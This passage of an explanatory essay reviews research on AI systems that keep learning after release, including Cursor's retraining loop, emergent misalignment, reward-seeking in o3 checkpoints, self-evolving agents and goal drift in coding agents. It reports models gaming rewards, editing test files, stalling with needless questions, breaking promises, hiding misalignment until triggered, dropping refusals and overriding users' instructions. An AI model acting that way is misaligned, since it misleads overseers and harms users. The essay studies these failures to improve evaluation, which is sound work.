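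*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes three forms of learning after release by how long the changes last. A system can use what it saw earlier in a session and lose it when the session ends, it can write to a store that it reads in later sessions, or its weights can change.

ChatGPT has had lasting memory since April 2024. At first it saved mainly what users told it to remember, and the notes went out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that automatically organises memories from past chats, and a stronger version followed in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, memory now has to work for hundreds of millions of users over several years. Because each user's memories differ, two people can use the same weights and get systems that behave differently.

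Some developers also change the weights very often. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described in March 2026 how it retrains its model Composer on live use. It collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into reward signals and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are not significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. For Cursor's code-completion model, ZenML, which keeps a database of such case studies, reports that releasing a version and collecting enough data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor keeps the cycle short because it wants nearly all the training data to come from the version it is training. In the general form of the loop, D(t) depends on p(t) by design.

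All of Composer's users share one model, so the company can test each version before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues reserve the term "continual learning" for systems that adapt automatically, possibly differently for each user, so they do not count a developer's new releases. They describe automatic changes to weights after release as a subject of research.

Cursor's loop has already produced some unwanted habits. The programming news site daily.dev reports, in a summary of the company's post, that the model learned to make broken tool calls, which avoided a negative reward, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Overall, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. This change was measured in real use and fits the forecast that a model's behavior will follow whatever its reward counts. The measurements don't show whether the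 habit of avoiding negative rewards spread to other kinds of work.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one task can change how a model behaves on very different ones. Betley and others named this effect emergent misalignment in a 2025 paper. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same kind of code, but in these examples the user requested it for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned.

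The examples without a warning fit both "write insecure code" and "act against the user", an ambiguity like the one in the blocks example. The request in the control made the second reading much less likely. So what the model learned depended on what the code implied about the assistant as well as on the code itself.

Broad misalignment can also appear when nobody has written any bad examples. It followed from reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating in a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others, which Højmark and colleagues cite in their work measuring reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy, tells the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, so that cheating no longer goes against its instructions. But Dubiński and others report in a 2026 paper that common remedies can hide the misalignment until something in the prompt triggers it, so a treated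 model might pass a general test while still being broadly misaligned.

Harmless traits can spread too. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after being rewarded in training for a "nerdy" conversational style.

The insecure-code experiment changed how the model generalised, since its answers shifted on subjects the new training never covered. But the researchers chose the data themselves and trained the model on it only once, so the result cannot show where a long series of such changes would lead, or whether different series would end in the same place.

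### Reward-seeking over one long training run

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that optimizes for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that optimizes for what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

The researchers wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party (users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law) prefers the opposite style. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy read about 20 million tokens. If each copy then wrote code in the style it had learned the grader preferred, the model was sensitive to its grader. The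 documents described what each party liked but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

The experiments needed two opposing parties. In early trials with only one, the models assumed that other parties would agree with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership approved of the law, and adopted the style.

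To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. The method identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. That may be right, but it also means a small preference for the grader is weak evidence by itself.

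They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a single o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned copies. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, sensitivity to the grader rose over the run, regardless of which other party the documents set against the grader. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the others.

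The researchers also tested whether the model would keep a promise, which matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
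| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A second scenario, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The early checkpoint broke its promise much more often before it read any documents, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made both copies think more about honesty. Comparing the two copies is therefore more informative than comparing either one with the original model.

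Both checkpoints learned from the same documents but acted on them differently, so the run changed how the model generalised. It moved the model away from what its developers wanted, which the data represented imperfectly. This is not drift in the sense of a learner moving away from its data, because the data came from a grader and the model learned to follow graders.

One run cannot show whether such training always leads to this result. Højmark and colleagues point to related evidence from another family of models. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easy to cheat in from those that were not, and that this distinction grew during training. The attempt to find reward-seeking in Olmo 3 failed, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result from their method might only mean that the documents did not work.

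Training on cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the files that tested their code. In one coding evaluation, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had learned something broader than how to do that, though how much broader seems to depend on the model.

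### Agents that become less safe as they improve

A self-improving agent can become less safe even if its developer never rewards bad behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improved themselves by changing their weights, their memory, their tools or the sequence of steps they follow.

One study tested models whose weights were updated by training on problems they had written and solved themselves. All of them gave fewer safe answers afterwards, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers also repeated the training for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion parameters, measuring safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually. An agent that learned to use a computer by choosing its own exercises also stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had previously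 avoided.

The measured change went the same way in every model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It looks like the slow, selective drift expected when a loop rewards only correct solutions. But some of the models started as plain text predictors, without the training that turns a model into an assistant, so part of the decline may come from their getting better at carrying out any request, including harmful ones. The experiment cannot separate this from a change in what the models are inclined to do.

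Memory had a larger effect. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt, although its weights had not changed. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A long prompt about getting code to work might weaken refusals whatever strategies it contained, and a comparison with unrelated text of the same length would have tested this.

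Other memory experiments simulated an agent's past instead of letting it accumulate one. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a questionable shortcut had earned good feedback, and then gave each agent a new case. In one case, a medical agent that had successfully calmed people in its history told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Agents built on seven leading models behaved unsafely in about 72% of cases on average, while the same models without the histories never did. Because the histories were artificial, the experiment measured how readily a model follows a bad lesson already in its memory, but not how often it would learn one.

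In another test, which came closer to real learning, a customer service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds and answered ten test questions after every ten rounds. The agent's safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. From then on, it associated refunds with high ratings.

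This resembles entrenchment, because one accident seems to have set a lasting rule. To confirm it, the researchers would have to repeat the run many times with the same users in different orders. If the agent eventually found the refund rule in every run, it would be converging on a bad rule, but if some runs never found it, early accidents would matter. In either case, the agent as a whole generalised differently after round 60, even though its language model was the same.

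Changing the steps a system follows can alter its behaviour without altering how its model generalises. Shao and colleagues let a system search for a better way to organise its coding work, and it settled on generating three solutions and combining or choosing among them. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time and the system always chose a solution over a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts did, with probability 0.363³, or 4.8%. The actual attempts were probably not independent, but the calculation shows that safety can drop sharply without any change in the model's values or priors.

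### Goal drift within one session

An agent's behaviour can also change during a single long session, even though its weights and lasting memory stay the same. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave coding agents a standing instruction and measured how often they broke it over 12 programming requests (*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, 2026).

Each instruction favoured one value over another. For example, one required the agent to keep users' data in its original form, under an authorised agreement, because other software needed it. Another required it to anonymise the data. In some runs, the researchers planted code comments supporting the opposite value, such as a warning that auditors had found personal data in the output. They tested three pairs of values in both directions, with and without the comments, and ran each combination ten times for each of three models.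 They also randomised the order of the requests, so a rise in violations over a session could not come from harder tasks at the end.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke instructions to keep the original data when comments argued for privacy, but they hardly ever broke the instruction to protect privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite, abandoning privacy when the comments argued for useful data and openly telling the user that it was exporting records without anonymizing them. When told to skip a security check to save time, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but under pressure from the comments it was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth request. Haiku 4.5 never broke it, and Grok broke it in one of its ten runs.

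Some violations did not reflect a preference. Even without the comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly failed to follow an instruction to write passwords directly into the code. A second check, which used another language model to look for deliberate violations, did not find that they had planned this, so they may have lost track of the instruction. Ten runs are too few to rule out occasional failures.

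The behaviour that Saebo and colleagues call goal drift therefore shows how a fixed model generalises when its instructions and its surroundings disagree. In two of the models, behaviour moved towards values that training had probably strengthened, much as a chain of learners returns to its prior. The third model moved in a different direction, which suggests that the starting point matters a great deal. However, the researchers staged the pressure, and nothing carried over to a new session. An agent that saved its own comments and read them the next day could carry the effect forward, but this experiment did not test that.

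### Why a test at release says less about later versions

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a learning system by its state z, which includes its weights, its memories and the current session. Given an input x, it draws its output from the distribution

p( output | z, x ).

Tests at release sample the behaviour that users will get from a frozen system, because z is the same for everyone. If the system keeps learning, z depends on each user's history, and those tests cover only the state every user starts from. The customer service agent would have passed its safety test after 50 rounds and failed it after 60.

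The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have done fairly well on an honesty test under those conditions. But its behaviour depended on a belief that later experience could change. If such a model learned after release that nobody was checking for honesty, it could start breaking promises without any change in how it weighs its grader's wishes against other people's. To predict this, developers would need to know how the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs, as well as how it behaves now.

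Frequent updates also make these models harder to evaluate. If Cursor ran its five-hour cycle continuously, the results of a 30-day evaluation would be 144 versions out of date by the time it finished. Quick automatic tests can keep up with a shared model, but even these become impractical when each user's copy learns separately.

### Sampling and forecasting trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing both a system's starting point and how it changes as it learns. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long series of sessions in a controlled environment. Some copies would receive scripted inputs, some would interact with simulated users who react to them, and some would choose their own tasks. The evaluators would pause the learning at regular intervals to measure each copy's abilities and tendencies. Varying the order of experience between copies would help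 distinguish convergence from entrenchment.

These records would then serve as training data for a model that predicts a system's later behaviour from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. After release, the model could warn developers that a particular copy was likely to develop problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example by Bigelow and others, who used a Bayesian model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a session. The full proposal has not had a comparable test.

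Forecasts could fail because small differences grow. If two copies of a model differ by 0.001 on a trait measured from 0 to 1, and each session multiplies the difference by 1.1, it will exceed 0.1 after 49 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 24 sessions. If each session instead multiplied the difference by 0.9, the copies would become more alike and forecasting would get easier with time.

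Another obstacle is that a system may be able to settle into several different states, like the urn that ends up all red or all blue. If one user history in 1,000 leads to a harmful state, 100,000 out of 100 million users would have a harmful copy, but a sample of 1,000 simulated histories would have a 37% chance of missing the problem. About 3,000 histories would give a 95% chance of finding it, provided that the simulated users resemble the real ones. Even if none of the simulated histories leads to a harmful state, one may still exist.

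A mathematical guarantee of eventual convergence may not help much either. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that even if a system's long-run behaviour does not depend on its starting point, we can't infer from this how it will behave over any limited period, as with the 1,000-to-one urn.

They therefore suggest that developers choose learning rules whose results are easier to forecast. One option is a contractive rule, which brings copies with the same experiences closer together. Another is to stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable. A system that seeks out novelty may become harder to predict, while one that avoids surprises may get stuck in a bad state. Contraction also doesn't guarantee that the copies end up in a good state, so a predictable system could reliably become harmful.

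### Remedies and the mistakes they can preserve

Little direct evidence supports the daily character training suggested in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* In the closest test, Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained 7-billion-parameter models a short course of safety training. Its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. A longer course might have worked better, and they did not repeat the safety training between further rounds of self-improvement.

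The chemistry experiment by Minder and colleagues provides better support for mixing safety data into later training, though training in that experiment ended after one round. Earlier preference data, in which people marked one answer as better than another, might protect a model's character in a similar way. Studies of model collapse suggest, however, that outside data protect only the behaviour they contain.

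Both remedies could also fail if the model has learned to follow its grader. Further training might then teach it what this particular grader rewards without changing how it treats graders in general. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for this from a 2025 study by Schoen and others, where training against deceptive behaviour generalised much less well when the model was more aware of being graded. Measuring the model's sensitivity to the grader before and after each round of character training would show whether the training had changed how it treats graders in general.

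Readable memory makes it easier to find the cause of a change, whereas a change in weights leaves no comparable record. Shao and colleagues could trace their service agent's collapse to one refund because the agent's experiences were stored in plain text. They also tried telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of its earlier drop. In the 40 artificial cases, unsafe behaviour fell from about 72% to 51%.

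Anything that holds a system to its earlier values or memories can also preserve its mistakes. GPT-5 mini's bias toward privacy and security led it to break legitimate instructions from its users. If developers kept retraining it on the preferences that produced this bias, they would probably preserve that fault. Preference data can also go out of date, as ChatGPT's saved memories did.

A harmful lesson may come from an accurate note, so deleting whatever looks wrong won't catch every problem. The service agent did receive a high rating after giving a refund, but it drew the wrong lesson from this, and someone checking its memory might see nothing to remove. Keeping the original record of an event next to any rule drawn from it would at least let people, or a later version of the agent, work out the rule again. The learner that estimated delivery times could recover from a collapsed prior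 only if it had kept its raw figures, and an agent that stores only its conclusions has the same weakness.
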